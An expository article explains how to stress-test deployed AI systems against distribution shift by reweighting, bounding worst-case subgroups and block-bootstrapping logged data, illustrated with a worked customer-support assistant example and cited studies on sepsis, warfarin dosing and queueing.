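# Stress-testing deployed AI systems against distribution shift by resampling past data

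## What a resampled stress test is, and what stationarity means

The data an AI system handles after deployment differs from the data its developers tested it on. Its users change, as do the products they ask about and the databases and software that supply its inputs. A resampled stress test estimates beforehand how much harm such changes could do. The developers start from the log, which is the stored record of the system's inputs, outputs and outcomes. They use cases from the log to build possible futures, or scenarios, and measure how often the system fails in each. The results show how badly the system could do if the future differs from the log in a stated way.

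The tester needs to state which parts of the data may change and how. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, consider a model that diagnoses a disease from patient records. A second hospital may have similar patients but order a certain blood test less often. In their method, the tester names the variables whose distribution may change (here, the test orders) and those whose distribution must stay the same (the patients' ages and histories). An algorithm then finds the part of the data, of a chosen size, on which the model does worst within those limits. When they let the whole patient mix vary instead, the worst case had a very different age distribution, so it didn't isolate the effect of a change in test orders. The tester also needs to state how harm is measured. Ren, Byun and Wilder (2024), in *Decision-Focused Evaluation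 of Worst-Case Distribution Shift*, found that for models that guide the allocation of scarce resources, the worst shift by one metric often differed significantly from the worst shift by another.

An ordinary test score is an average over cases held out of training, so a system can score well and still fail often on a small group of cases. The average doesn't show how performance would change if that group grew. Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that cross-validation and the simple bootstrap, two standard tools for such evaluations, assume that training and test data come from the same distribution.

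In attack-based testing, by contrast, testers write or select inputs that they expect to cause failures. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, regard such tests as crucial for rare and severe failures, but prompts chosen for difficulty do not represent real use and are a poor guide to how often a failure will occur. Resampling cannot produce kinds of messages that are absent from the past data, and somebody who wants to break a support assistant may send messages unlike any a customer has ever sent. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) therefore presents simulation from past conversations as a complement to targeted evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave).

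### A worked example and three operations

An imaginary customer-support assistant has a log of 10,000 conversations, 1,000 from each of ten weeks. Most are simple questions, such as how to change a password. The rest are tool tasks, in which the assistant must operate another program, for instance to find an order and issue a refund.

| Kind of conversation | Share of the log | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
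| Simple questions | 90% | 2% |
| Tool tasks | 10% | 12% |
| All conversations | 100% | 3.0% |

The share of tool tasks was not constant. It rose in a straight line from 5% in week 1 to 15% in week 10.

The developers can make scenarios from this log by three operations.

- Reweighting gives some recorded cases more influence on the result than others, by means of a number called an importance weight. They could let each tool task count several times over, to estimate the error rate of a service in which such tasks are far more common.
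- Reordering puts recorded cases into a new sequence, usually by a block bootstrap, which moves whole stretches of consecutive cases. They could place several bad days one after another, to see whether the staff who correct the assistant's mistakes would keep up.
- Replay runs recorded cases through a new model. They could give a proposed replacement each conversation up to a customer's message and grade the reply that it writes.

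Reordering the cases leaves a plain error rate unchanged. It makes a difference only when something carries over from one case to the next, such as a queue of complaints or a model that keeps learning.

These scenarios are synthetic only in how they combine real cases. Each tool task in the reweighted set is a conversation that some customer had, but no week had that many of them. Replay is more synthetic, because the reply is new and only the conversation before it comes from the log. Other kinds of stress testing invent the cases too. In *Meta-learning and Data Augmentation for Stress Testing Forecasting Models*, Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues (2024) wanted to learn which conditions lead a forecasting model to make large errors. Large errors are rare, so they made extra examples with SMOTE, which interpolates between similar recorded cases. The invented examples fill gaps in the data,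 but some may describe cases that could never occur.

Real cases avoid that risk, but Subbaswamy and colleagues write that testers can only change how often recorded events occur, and cannot evaluate a situation that the data do not contain. They give the example of a model with data only from an emergency department. Reweighting those patients cannot give a reliable estimate of how the model would perform in intensive care, where things happen that cannot happen in an emergency department.

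### What can shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the data developers used to build or test a system and the distribution of the data it receives in deployment. If X is an input and Y is its outcome, such as the correct label or whether the reply was right, then P(X) is the mix of inputs and P(Y|X) is the distribution of the outcome given the input. Souza, dos Reis and colleagues (2020) use these terms to define three kinds of shift in *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data*.

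In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. For example, customers might ask for more refunds while refund requests stay as hard as they were before. The mix of tasks can change a lot. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, classified conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. Simple information lookup fell from 62.4% of tasks in the first ten days to 49.2% in the last ten, while text generation rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. These shares show that P(X) changed, but they are not evidence about whether P(Y|X) changed too.

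A changed mix can affect even a capable language model, though the best measurement so far comes from small ones. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) fine-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on prompts from one period, user group or region. GPT-4o then judged each model against a counterpart trained on data from the test setting. The models without such data lost 73% of the comparisons on average, which does not mean that their quality fell by 73%. The prompts also came from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that over-represents heavy users, according to Hicke and Tomlinson.

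In label shift, which Souza and colleagues call prior probability shift, the proportions of the outcomes, P(Y), change, while the distribution of inputs for each outcome, P(X|Y), stays the same. Suppose a bank uses an AI filter to spot fraudulent messages and a wave of fraud begins. Fraudulent messages become more common but read the same as before. An ambiguous message is now more likely to be fraud than it was a month ago, so P(Y|X) can change too. A tester who treats the wave as covariate shift will wrongly assume that P(Y|X) stays fixed.

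In concept shift, the distribution of the outcome given the input changes. For example, a shop might shorten its return period from 60 days to 30. Customers still ask whether they can return a coat after six weeks, but the correct answer has changed from yes to no. If the input distribution P(X) stays the same, no monitor that checks only inputs can detect the change.

Terms for distribution shift vary between authors. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution of X and Y, so a work on concept drift may well be about what others call covariate shift.

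The kinds of shift are harder to tell apart in practice than to define. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music streaming service. Recorded activity may drop because people listen less, or because a fault in the data pipeline fails to match users to their listening records and fills the gap with zeros. The data look similar either way. Leest and colleagues simulated each case, reweighted older labelled data to match the new inputs, and estimated the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1. The estimate was off by 0.01 when behaviour had really changed, but by 0.16 when the cause was the fault. In the fault case, assuming that nothing had happened gave a smaller error of 0.09. Many of the users with zeros were in fact active and unlikely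 to leave, so the same recorded activity now went with a different chance of leaving, although the users themselves had not changed.

### How a shift arrives

Two services can reach the same new mix of requests in quite different ways. The literature on data streams distinguishes four patterns of change.

An abrupt change happens between one case and the next, as when a company launches a product on a Monday and its assistant gets questions that nobody had asked the day before. In a gradual change, old and new kinds of cases coexist, and the new kind takes a growing share. For example, while a firm moves its customers from an old app to a new one, each question concerns one app or the other, and more of them concern the new one each week. An incremental change passes through intermediate stages, as when users write slightly longer and more detailed requests every month. In a recurring change,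 an earlier state comes back, as when exam season returns each year for a homework assistant.

These definitions are from Souza and colleagues, but usage varies here too. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues, 2025) uses "gradual drift" for a slow change in the mean or variance, which is closer to what Souza and colleagues call incremental drift.

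Gradual and incremental change can look the same in an average. In the Copilot data, the complexity of users' messages rose by a factor of about 1.5 over the six months, mostly because new users differed from earlier ones. Hicke and Tomlinson followed individual users and found that they had changed rather little. The average alone looks the same as if existing users were slowly learning to write better prompts. By the definitions above, the rise is mainly gradual change, which is more convenient for a tester because the log may already contain early examples of the new users. The support assistant's rise in tool tasks is also gradual, since the proportion shifts between two distinct kinds of conversation.

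Recurring change makes it hard to decide how much past data to use. A long window of past conversations covers more uses and is less sensitive to the season, but the most recent data may be closer to future traffic. Williams and colleagues chose the long window and later thought recent data might have been better.

### Stationarity and exchangeability

Leest and colleagues observe that developers usually deploy a trained model assuming that the data it receives will be stationary. A sequence of cases is stationary if the joint distribution of any stretch of it does not depend on when the stretch begins. In symbols, where Zᵢ is the input and outcome of case i, Z₁, …, Zₖ have the same joint distribution as Zₜ₊₁, …, Zₜ₊ₖ for every length k and every delay t. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) treats the failure of this condition as equivalent to concept drift in the broad sense.

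The word "joint" matters because stationarity depends on how outcomes vary together, as well as on the distribution of each one. Suppose an assistant fails in 3% of conversations throughout the year. Until June the failures are scattered. From June they come in runs, because a server now breaks down occasionally and spoils fifty conversations in a row. Each conversation is as likely to fail as before, but the sequence is not stationary, because a stretch of fifty conversations in July has a different joint distribution from one in May. Some papers, including *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023), use a weaker definition that considers only the distribution at each moment. By that definition, nothing has changed.

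Data are exchangeable if every reordering of them is equally probable, which is a stronger property than stationarity. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeable data need not be independent. *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (2025) illustrates this with two urns that hold black and white balls in different ratios. Suppose somebody picks an urn at random, without telling us which, and draws from it repeatedly, returning the ball each time. The order of the colours carries no information, so the draws are exchangeable. They are not independent, because each black ball drawn makes it more likely that the urn is the one with the higher proportion of black balls, and therefore that the next ball will be black.

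An infinite exchangeable sequence is always stationary, a standard result that *Asymptotic Stability of Empirical Processes and Related Functionals* (2017) restates, but a stationary sequence need not be exchangeable. If the server had been breaking down at the same rate all year, the assistant's record could be stationary. It still wouldn't be exchangeable, because shuffling it would scatter the runs of failures and produce a far less probable record. The record in the worked example is neither stationary nor exchangeable, since the share of tool tasks rises from week to week.

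Some evidence on how much it matters which assumption fails comes from conformal prediction, a method that uses a model's past errors to put a range around each new prediction, with a guaranteed chance that the range contains the true value. The guarantee depends on exchangeability, and Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, call even short-range dependence in time a strong violation of it. The method still performs well on many time series. Stocker and colleagues conclude that the guarantee very nearly holds if the data are stationary and the dependence is weak, and that the real problem is distribution shift. This probably applies to a scenario whose result is an average error rate, but it does not apply to one about queues or outages, because those scenarios test the effect of runs of bad cases.

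A stress test against shift assumes that some part of the process is stationary while another part changes. Reweighting usually assumes that P(Y|X) stays fixed. A block bootstrap varies the order of the blocks and assumes that what happens inside a block remains typical. Replay swaps the model and assumes that future users will open their conversations much as past users did.

A single log can't show whether the chosen part is really stationary, because stationarity is a property of the process that produces the data, and the log is one run of that process. In an example from Hinder and colleagues, a quantity starts at +1 or −1 with equal probability and changes sign exactly once, at a random moment. The two values are equally likely at every point in time, so the process is stationary, yet every record of it contains one jump. The length of the window also matters, since a long window can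 merge periods that shorter ones would reveal as distinct, as Souza and colleagues note. The same doubt applies to the support assistant's ten weeks. The climb from 5% to 15% may be the start of a lasting trend or the rising half of a yearly cycle that will bring the share back down by spring, and the 10,000 conversations would look the same in both cases.

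## Reweighting past data to change the mix of inputs

The developers can reweight the 1,000 tool tasks in the log to estimate how often the support assistant would fail in a week with 40% tool tasks, although no recorded week had more than 15%.

### The identity and its two conditions

A loss is a number that measures how badly the system did on one case. Here it is 1 for a wrong reply and 0 for a correct one, so an average loss is an error rate. Let P(x) be the share of inputs of kind x in the log, Q(x) their share in the scenario, and r(x) the average loss on them. The average loss in the scenario is the sum of Q(x)·r(x) over all kinds of input. Multiplying and dividing each term by P(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

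Σ Q(x)·r(x) = Σ P(x)·w(x)·r(x), where w(x) = Q(x)/P(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the log in which each loss is multiplied by w(x), the importance weight. The developers can compute this average from the recorded losses and their weights, even though they have no data from the scenario.

The calculation needs overlap, meaning P(x) must be above zero wherever Q(x) is. If the company is about to start selling in Brazil and the log has no conversations in Portuguese, computing the weight for such a conversation would require dividing by zero. The shift must also be a covariate shift, in which the outcome given the input stays the same, because the same r(x) appears on both sides. *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms* (Singh, Sarna and colleagues, 2023) relies on the same two conditions to bound how often a prediction will miss by more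 than a set amount.

For a scenario with 40% tool tasks, each tool task gets a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4 and each simple question gets a weight of 0.6/0.9 = 0.667. The reweighted error rate is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 12% = 6.0%, twice the rate in the log.

| Share of tool tasks | Weight of a tool task | Weight of a simple question | Error rate | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (the log) | 1 | 1 | 3.0% | 10,000 |
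| 40% | 4 | 0.667 | 6.0% | 5,000 |
| 80% | 8 | 0.222 | 10.0% | about 1,550 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 12.0% | 1,000 |

With only two kinds of conversation, the developers could have worked out these error rates without weights. Weights become useful when inputs differ in many ways at once, such as language, length, product and customer type. Once each case has a weight, the developers can also use the weights to estimate other things about the scenario, such as its cost.

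### How much data the weights leave

An estimate that relies mostly on a few heavily weighted cases is less precise than the size of the log suggests. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

In the 40% scenario, the weights add up to 10,000. Their squares add up to 9,000 × 0.444 + 1,000 × 16 = 20,000, so the effective sample size is 10,000²/20,000 = 5,000. In the 80% scenario, it falls to about 1,550 because 80% of the weight is on the 1,000 tool tasks.

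The formula is only approximate because it uses the weights and ignores the losses. It is exact if losses vary equally for every kind of case, but here the tool tasks have both larger weights and more variable outcomes. The weighted estimate has a standard error of about 0.42 percentage points, compared with 0.34 for an ordinary sample of 5,000 conversations with a 6% error rate.

Even when overlap holds, the past data may contain too few relevant examples to be useful. Suppose two of the 10,000 conversations concern a new product, and the developers want a scenario in which 20% do. Each of the two gets a weight of 1,000, and the effective sample size falls to about 50. Even that figure overstates the estimate's reliability, because a fifth of the result depends on how the assistant did in two conversations. Failures that are themselves very rare need other sampling methods.

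### A change that the weights cannot show

Now suppose the share of tool tasks rises to 40% because the company has replaced its order database, and the assistant gets 24% of tool tasks wrong with the new database instead of 12%. The true error rate is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 24% = 10.8%, but the estimate from the reweighted log is still 6.0%. No weighting by kind of conversation can reveal the difference, because all the tool tasks in the log used the old database. The effective sample size can't reveal it either, because it is 5,000 in both cases.

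The developers can at least check whether the error rate on tool tasks was steady during the ten weeks. But at a 12% error rate, they would expect only about 6 failures among the 50 tool tasks in week 1 and 18 among the 150 in week 10, so they could distinguish only a large change from chance. Even if the rate was steady, a new database next month could change it.

### Worst-case subpopulations

Developers seldom know in advance how the mix of inputs will change. They can instead set a limit on how far it may change and look for the worst result within that limit. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) sets the limit by group size. The tester picks some attributes Z, such as the customer's language and the kind of request, and a minimum size α, such as 20% of the log. The result is the highest average loss among all groups of at least that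 size that can be defined by those attributes.

The tester doesn't have to name the group beforehand. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Its error varied much more between combinations of age and race than between age groups or between races, so a tester who checked age and race only separately would have missed the combinations with the largest error.

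In terms of weights, the rule is that no case may count more than 1/α times:

W(α) = the largest Σ Q(z)·r(z) for which Q(z) ≤ P(z)/α for every z

To find this maximum, one sorts the cases by r(z), gives each case in the worst share α a weight of 1/α, and drops the rest. In the example, the worst 20% of the log consists of all 1,000 tool tasks and any 1,000 simple questions, which together have an error rate of 7%.

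W(α) is the average of the worst share α of a distribution of losses. In finance the same quantity has the name conditional value at risk, and investors use it to describe their average loss on their worst days. The link is useful because it replaces a search over all possible groups with a search for one number, η:

W(α) = the smallest value, over all η, of η + E[max(r(Z) − η, 0)]/α

Here E is the average over the log. The best η is the loss at the edge of the worst group, which is 2% in the example. The formula then gives 2% + (0.1 × 10%)/0.2 = 7%, as before.

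The method lets the mix of Z vary freely within the size limit but holds the average loss for each value of Z fixed. That average is hard to measure because a single conversation is either right or wrong. Sorting conversations by their own outcomes would be a mistake, because the worst 2,000 would then include all 300 failures in the log, for an error rate of 15%, and many of those failures were bad luck on ordinary questions. Li and colleagues therefore fit a model that predicts the loss from Z on one part of the data, apply it to another part, and correct for the model's error.

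The warfarin experiment compared four dosing models on 4,788 patients, using every recorded feature as Z. Linear regression, the simplest model, did about as well as the others even in the worst 5% of patients, but all four did badly there, with a loss up to six times the average. The paper suggests choosing the subgroup size from a group that matters in practice. In these data, 5% is the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over.

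A worst case of this kind can be far too pessimistic. When Z includes every feature, the worst 5% may be patients who have little in common and would never make up a hospital's whole intake. Li and colleagues accept that including every feature was extra conservative, but argue that a dosing model should work for every patient. In their test on satellite images, the worst-case results also identified the model that did best on later images. They repeated that test with only region and year in Z.

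They also offer a way to avoid choosing α. The tester sets the highest acceptable loss and reports α*, the smallest group size at which the worst case does not exceed it. In the example, W(α) = 2% + 1%/α for any α of at least 10%, so a limit of 5% gives α* = 1/3. This means that any third of the traffic, if selected by kind of conversation, has an error rate of at most 5%. Someone still has to judge whether future traffic could resemble a smaller group with a higher error rate.

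### Shifts in chosen conditional distributions

One way to make the worst case less extreme is to forbid some of the changes, as Subbaswamy and colleagues do when they let test orders vary but not the patients. They divide the variables into a fixed set Z, a set W that may shift given Z, and the remainder V. The joint distribution is then P(V|W,Z)·P(W|Z)·P(Z), and only the middle factor changes. With α for the size of the group, as above, the rule for the weights is:

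maximise E[w(W,Z)·r(W,Z)], with 0 ≤ w ≤ 1/α and E[w|Z] = 1 for every value of Z

The last condition keeps the distribution of Z unchanged, which means taking the worst share α within each value of Z instead of the worst share overall.

Suppose that 2,000 of the assistant's conversations are with business customers and 8,000 with private ones, and that businesses account for 600 of the tool tasks and private customers for 400. The developers expect the requests to change but the balance of customers to stay the same, so they take the worst 20% of each group. This gives them 400 business conversations, all of which are tool tasks, and 1,600 private ones, of which 400 are tool tasks. The error rate on this sample is 6%, compared with 7% when the balance of customers is also allowed to change.

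Subbaswamy and colleagues tried the method on a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They had data on 278,947 emergency visits to one hospital and kept 10,000 patients for evaluation. Doctors there ordered a certain laboratory test for 11% of patients, compared with 23% at a second hospital in the same network with similar patients. The researchers held demographics and disease status fixed. In the first hospital's data, the group on which the model performed worst had a 23% testing rate when it made up 39% of patients. The model's actual accuracy at the second hospital was close to the estimate for that group and well within the 95% confidence interval.

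The close match is encouraging, but it comes from one model and one pair of related hospitals. The worst case should be a lower limit on accuracy, so the match also means the second hospital differed in nearly the most harmful way the method allowed. There is no reason to expect the next hospital to differ as harmfully.

Thams, Oberst and Sontag, in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, object that even these restricted groups can be implausible. In a simulated example, doctors test 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones. For any group size below 27%, the worst case is a group in which doctors tested every healthy patient and no sick ones. Such a group exists in the data, because 27% of the healthy patients had the test and 27% of the sick ones did not, but no hospital tests patients that way.

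Subbaswamy and colleagues don't answer this directly, but they look at who is in the worst group. In the sepsis data, the smaller the group, the weaker the link between having the disease and being tested. They conclude that the model would do worse at a hospital that tests patients widely instead of selectively. Judging whether such a hospital is likely is easier than judging whether 39% is the right size.

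Li and colleagues argue that the estimator removes less bias than Subbaswamy and colleagues claim, and that the proof contains errors. These objections concern the accuracy of the estimates and their confidence intervals, not the definition of the worst case. Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that for very small groups, the variance grows quickly and the method may underestimate the worst loss.

### Parametric shifts in causal mechanisms

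Thams and colleagues prefer to describe the shift directly, as a change to a causal mechanism. A causal mechanism is the conditional distribution of a variable given its causes, such as the probability that a doctor orders a test given the patient's age and illness. The tester changes this mechanism using a formula with a few adjustable numbers, δ, and limits the size of those numbers. All other mechanisms stay the same.

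For a yes-or-no variable T, the formula adds δ to the log-odds η, the logarithm of the odds that T is 1. The importance weight is then:

w = e^(δT) · (1 + e^η)/(1 + e^(η+δ))

Let T be 1 for a tool task. In the logged data, the odds of a tool task are 1 to 9. Adding δ = 1.79 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by 6, which raises the share of tool tasks to 40%, and the formula again gives the weights 4 and 0.667. If the developers cap δ at 2, the share can rise to 45% and the error rate to 6.5%. They could also use one δ for business customers and another for private customers, and limit the difference between them. Thams and colleagues would use this kind of limit to rule out the hospital that tests only healthy patients.

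With many δs, it becomes hard to find the worst combination. The reweighted loss can have many separate peaks, and it is least reliable where the weights are large. Thams and colleagues therefore approximate it near δ = 0 by a quadratic function. With a single δ this is:

loss(δ) ≈ loss(0) + aδ + ½bδ²

Here a is the covariance between the loss and T, and b is the covariance between the loss and the squared distance of T from its mean, both computed from the log. If the mechanism has causes Z, a and b are instead averages of the covariances among cases with the same Z. The calculation uses no weights. For the assistant, a is 0.9 percentage points and b is 0.72. The approximation gives 5.8% at a share of 40%, where the exact figure is 6.0%. At 80% it gives nearly 11% instead of 10%, so it is best used for small shifts.

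They tested both approaches on a classifier that sorts pictures of faces into male and female. The faces came from an image generator, so they could produce new pictures under any shift and measure the true accuracy. Each shift was defined by 31 numbers, which changed how often attributes such as baldness or lipstick occurred, given age and gender. Across 100 simulated data sets, the quadratic method found shifts that lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average. Searching with importance weights found milder shifts, with a true accuracy of 88.9%. The quadratic method's shift was the more harmful in 96% of the data sets.

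The weighted search also produced an accuracy estimate of 82.1%, which was nearly seven points too low, probably because a search for the highest loss favours shifts that happen to put large weights on a few errors. When Thams and colleagues used importance weights only to evaluate the shift that the quadratic method had found, the estimates were as good as the quadratic ones. Weighting is evidently much safer for a scenario fixed in advance than for one picked because its result was bad.

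The result depends heavily on which mechanisms the tester thought of. A change in the pictures themselves, such as a new kind of camera, is outside the set of shifts tested if the data do not record the camera. Thams and colleagues warn that a worst case may be misleadingly mild if the chosen shifts leave out important real ones. But they claim that the method lets people read and argue about the assumed change, which is harder with a group defined only by its size.

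### The smallest change that reaches a stated loss

It is also possible to start from the result. The tester states a loss that would be unacceptable and asks how much the data would have to change to produce it. A common measure of the change is relative entropy, also known as Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x)·log(Q(x)/P(x))

It is zero if the scenario has the same mix as the log and grows as the two move apart. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, define the stability of a system at a loss y as the smallest relative entropy of any scenario whose average loss is at least y. The weights that achieve it are exponential in the loss:

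w(x) = e^(λr(x)) / E[e^(λr(X))]

The number λ is just large enough for the weighted average to equal y. For the assistant, y = 6% gives λ = 17.9, a relative entropy of 0.31 and the same weights as before, 4 and 0.667, because with only two kinds of conversation, only one mix has that error rate. An error rate of 10% requires a relative entropy of 1.36. With many kinds of conversation, the exponential weights are larger for the kinds on which the assistant does worse, but no kind is dropped completely.

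These figures don't measure how likely the change is. Relative entropy does govern how rarely a random sample from an unchanged distribution would have such an extreme average. If the developers drew 100 conversations at random from the log, the chance of getting 40 or more tool tasks would be less than one in a trillion, but a product launch could raise the share of tool tasks to 40% within a week.

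Pesenti, Millossovich and Tsanakas (2018), in *Reverse sensitivity testing*, reweight simulated scenarios to find which inputs a risk model is sensitive to. Their example is an insurer whose total loss depends on two lines of business, on inflation, and on whether its reinsurer defaults. They simulated 100,000 scenarios and calculated the value at risk, the level that the loss stays below with 90% probability. They then found the smallest change to the scenarios' weights, measured by relative entropy, that would raise this level by 10%. If q is the raised level, every scenario with a loss below q gets the weight 0.9/P(loss < q) and every other scenario gets 0.1/P(loss ≥ q). The tester then compares the distribution of each input before and after weighting. If an input's distribution has changed a lot, the risk is sensitive to that input. The method reuses the original simulations, which helps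 when the model is slow to run. Portfolio managers use a closely related calculation, entropy pooling, to adjust a set of market scenarios to their own views.

What reweighting leaves fixed depends on which variables determine the weights. Pesenti and colleagues weight by the output, which in their model follows exactly from the inputs. The outcome of a conversation with the assistant doesn't follow exactly from its kind, so weighting by outcome also changes the error rate within each kind. The smallest change that raises the overall error rate from 3% to 6% gives every failed conversation a weight of 2 and every other one 0.97, with a relative entropy of only 0.012. The share of tool tasks hardly moves, from 10% to 10.9%, but the error rate on them rises to 22%, so this scenario is mostly concept shift. To test a change in the mix, the developers have to weight by the average loss for each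 kind of input, as in the calculation with λ.

Namkoong and colleagues do this for prediction models. For systems whose cost comes from a whole simulated run, they weight by the cost itself. In one experiment, they simulated a server that handles three types of job, where the cost grows with the square of each job's delay. They compared three rules for choosing the next job and set y at about twice the lowest average cost among the three.

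| Rule | Average cost | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network (trained in the simulator) | 1,862 | 0.157 |
| Generalised c-μ rule (a classical formula) | 1,929 | 0.212 |
| First in, first out | 2,346 | 0.039 |

The trained network had the lowest average cost, but doubling that cost took a smaller change than raising the classical rule's cost to the same level. When Namkoong and colleagues then simulated five specific changes, including a sudden surge of jobs and a gradual slowdown of the server, the classical rule held up considerably better than the network. They caution that the measure may be uninformative when the real shift does not resemble the worst case.

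Namkoong and colleagues claim that their approach has an advantage because people find it easier to name a tolerable loss than a plausible size of shift. In the same experiment, conditional value at risk ranked the three rules differently depending on the chosen α. The choice of variables remains a problem, however, and they leave open how to make it. In a second experiment, they predicted visits to the doctor from a national health survey, using three models with test errors of 14.87%, 15.03% and 15.29%. With one list of variables, the model with the lowest error was clearly the least stable, and data from later survey years confirmed this. With another list, logistic regression looked more stable than a random forest, though the two did about equally well in those years.

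A stability figure also covers only shifts within the range of the log, because any shift outside it has infinite relative entropy. If the log contains no customers who write in Portuguese, the figure doesn't measure how stable the assistant would be with them.

### When the log holds only some of the outcomes

So far, the developers have known whether each reply was right. In practice, people have to check the replies, and they tend to check some kinds of case more than others. Suppose reviewers grade half of the tool tasks (500 conversations) and a tenth of the simple questions (900 conversations). The error rate in the graded conversations is 5.6%, compared with 3.0% in the whole log. If the developers apply the weights 4 and 0.667 to the graded conversations alone, they estimate an error rate of 9.7% for the 40% scenario instead of 6.0%.

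Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, show how to correct for both problems together. Let D be 1 for a case with a recorded outcome and 0 for any other, let π(x) be the chance that an input of kind x gets one, and let L be the loss. Then:

average loss in the scenario = E[ Q(X)/P(X) · D/π(X) · L ]

A graded tool task now has a weight of 4/0.5 = 8, and a graded simple question has one of 0.667/0.1 = 6.67. These weights bring the estimate back to 6.0%.

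The formula requires that the outcome given the input stay unchanged and that overlap hold in a form that puts an upper limit on the weights. The grading must also meet two conditions. First, every kind of case must have some chance of a recorded outcome. Second, among cases with the same input, that chance must not depend on the outcome. The reviewers in the example meet the second condition if they pick conversations at random within each kind. They violate it if they grade only conversations that led to a complaint, because wrong replies draw more complaints. Ulichney and Coston note that the available data cannot test this condition or the one that the outcome given the input stays unchanged.

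In the hospital application, the evaluator has inputs from the new population but no outcomes. To get the weights, the evaluator trains a classifier to tell the new hospital's patients from the old one's. If the classifier gives a patient probability g of coming from the new hospital, the weight is g/(1 − g), multiplied by the number of old patients divided by the number of new ones. Very large weights would make a plain weighted average unstable, so the evaluator also fits a model that predicts the loss from the input, averages its predictions over the new hospital's patients, and uses the weights only to correct that model's errors.

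They tested this on a US database of more than 200,000 intensive care admissions. They evaluated a model trained at one hospital, using three other hospitals with a different mix of ages and ethnicities to represent its future use. The patients were real, but the outcomes were simulated so that the true error was known. The combined estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals. Correcting only for the difference in patients overestimated the error, and the gap widened as outcomes were recorded more unevenly. The combined estimator's advantage was smaller in total error, which includes random variation. A method with a single correction did about as well at two of the hospitals, and at the third the uncertainty was too great to rank the methods.

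Ulichney and Coston also used real laboratory results, which exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. The methods often gave different answers, but without the missing results nobody can tell which was most accurate. In further simulations, they broke the conditions one at a time. When they changed how the outcome depends on the input, every estimator, including their own, became more biased as the change grew.

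## Reordering past data to make new sequences

Reweighting ignores when each conversation took place, but some harm depends on the order in which cases arrive. Suppose the company's staff can correct five of the assistant's mistakes a day. Over ten days, the assistant makes two mistakes on each of seven days and ten on each of the other three. The staff could correct 50 mistakes in that time, and the assistant makes only 44. If at least two good days separate the bad ones, the staff never end a day with more than five mistakes left over, but if the three bad days come in a row, they end the third with 15 left over.

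Order matters in other ways too. A model that retrains every week responds differently to a sudden change than to a slow one. An assistant with a memory can repeat an early mistake in later conversations. A monitor that raises an alarm after 20 failures in an hour will react to a burst but not to the same failures spread over a day. A service with a monthly budget for human review can use it up in the first week.

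### What shuffling destroys

The simplest way to make a new sequence is to draw single cases from the log at random. This keeps the mix of cases the same on average, but it breaks every link between neighbouring cases, so runs of failures, weekly cycles and trends disappear.

Suppose six server breakdowns caused all 300 failures in the log, each spoiling fifty conversations in a row. Another ten weeks could easily have three breakdowns or nine, so the error rate would vary between ten-week periods with a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points. Sequences made by drawing single conversations have a standard deviation of only 0.17 points.

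In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) show a similar loss in real data, using records of the electricity transferred between two Australian states over two and a half years. At each step, they fitted a linear model to the past records and used conformal prediction to produce a range that should have contained the next value 90% of the time. With the records in their true order, the ranges contained 85.2% of the values, because the transfers became noisier in the middle of the period. When the researchers shuffled the same 3,444 records, the figure was 89.9%, so a tester with only the shuffled data would have missed the problem.

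### Three block bootstraps

In a block bootstrap, the links between neighbours survive within each block. Künsch, and separately Liu and Singh, proposed the moving-block version. For a log of n cases and a block length of b, it works as follows:

1. List every block of b consecutive cases. There are n − b + 1 of them, and they overlap.
2. Draw n/b blocks at random, with replacement.
3. Join them in the order drawn.

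With 10,000 conversations and blocks of 500, there are 9,501 possible blocks, and each new sequence consists of 20.

Conversations near either end of the log belong to fewer blocks, so they are sampled less often. The newest conversation is in only one block, which is a problem if recent data are the best guide to the future. Politis and Romano's circular block bootstrap treats the log as a ring, so a block that reaches the end continues from the beginning. Every conversation then belongs to exactly b blocks, but some blocks join the newest conversations to the oldest.

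The same two statisticians proposed the stationary bootstrap, in which the length of each block is random, with an average of ℓ:

1. Pick a case in the log at random and copy it.
2. With probability 1 − 1/ℓ, copy the case that follows it in the log, returning to the first case after the last. Otherwise, pick a new case at random.
3. Repeat step 2 until the sequence has n cases.

The stationary bootstrap is named for the sequences it produces. A jump is equally likely at every position, so the new sequence is stationary even if the log is not. *Joint Prediction Regions for time-series models* (2024) points out that blocks of fixed length don't quite achieve this. But if the log has a trend, a stationary sequence is a poor imitation of it.

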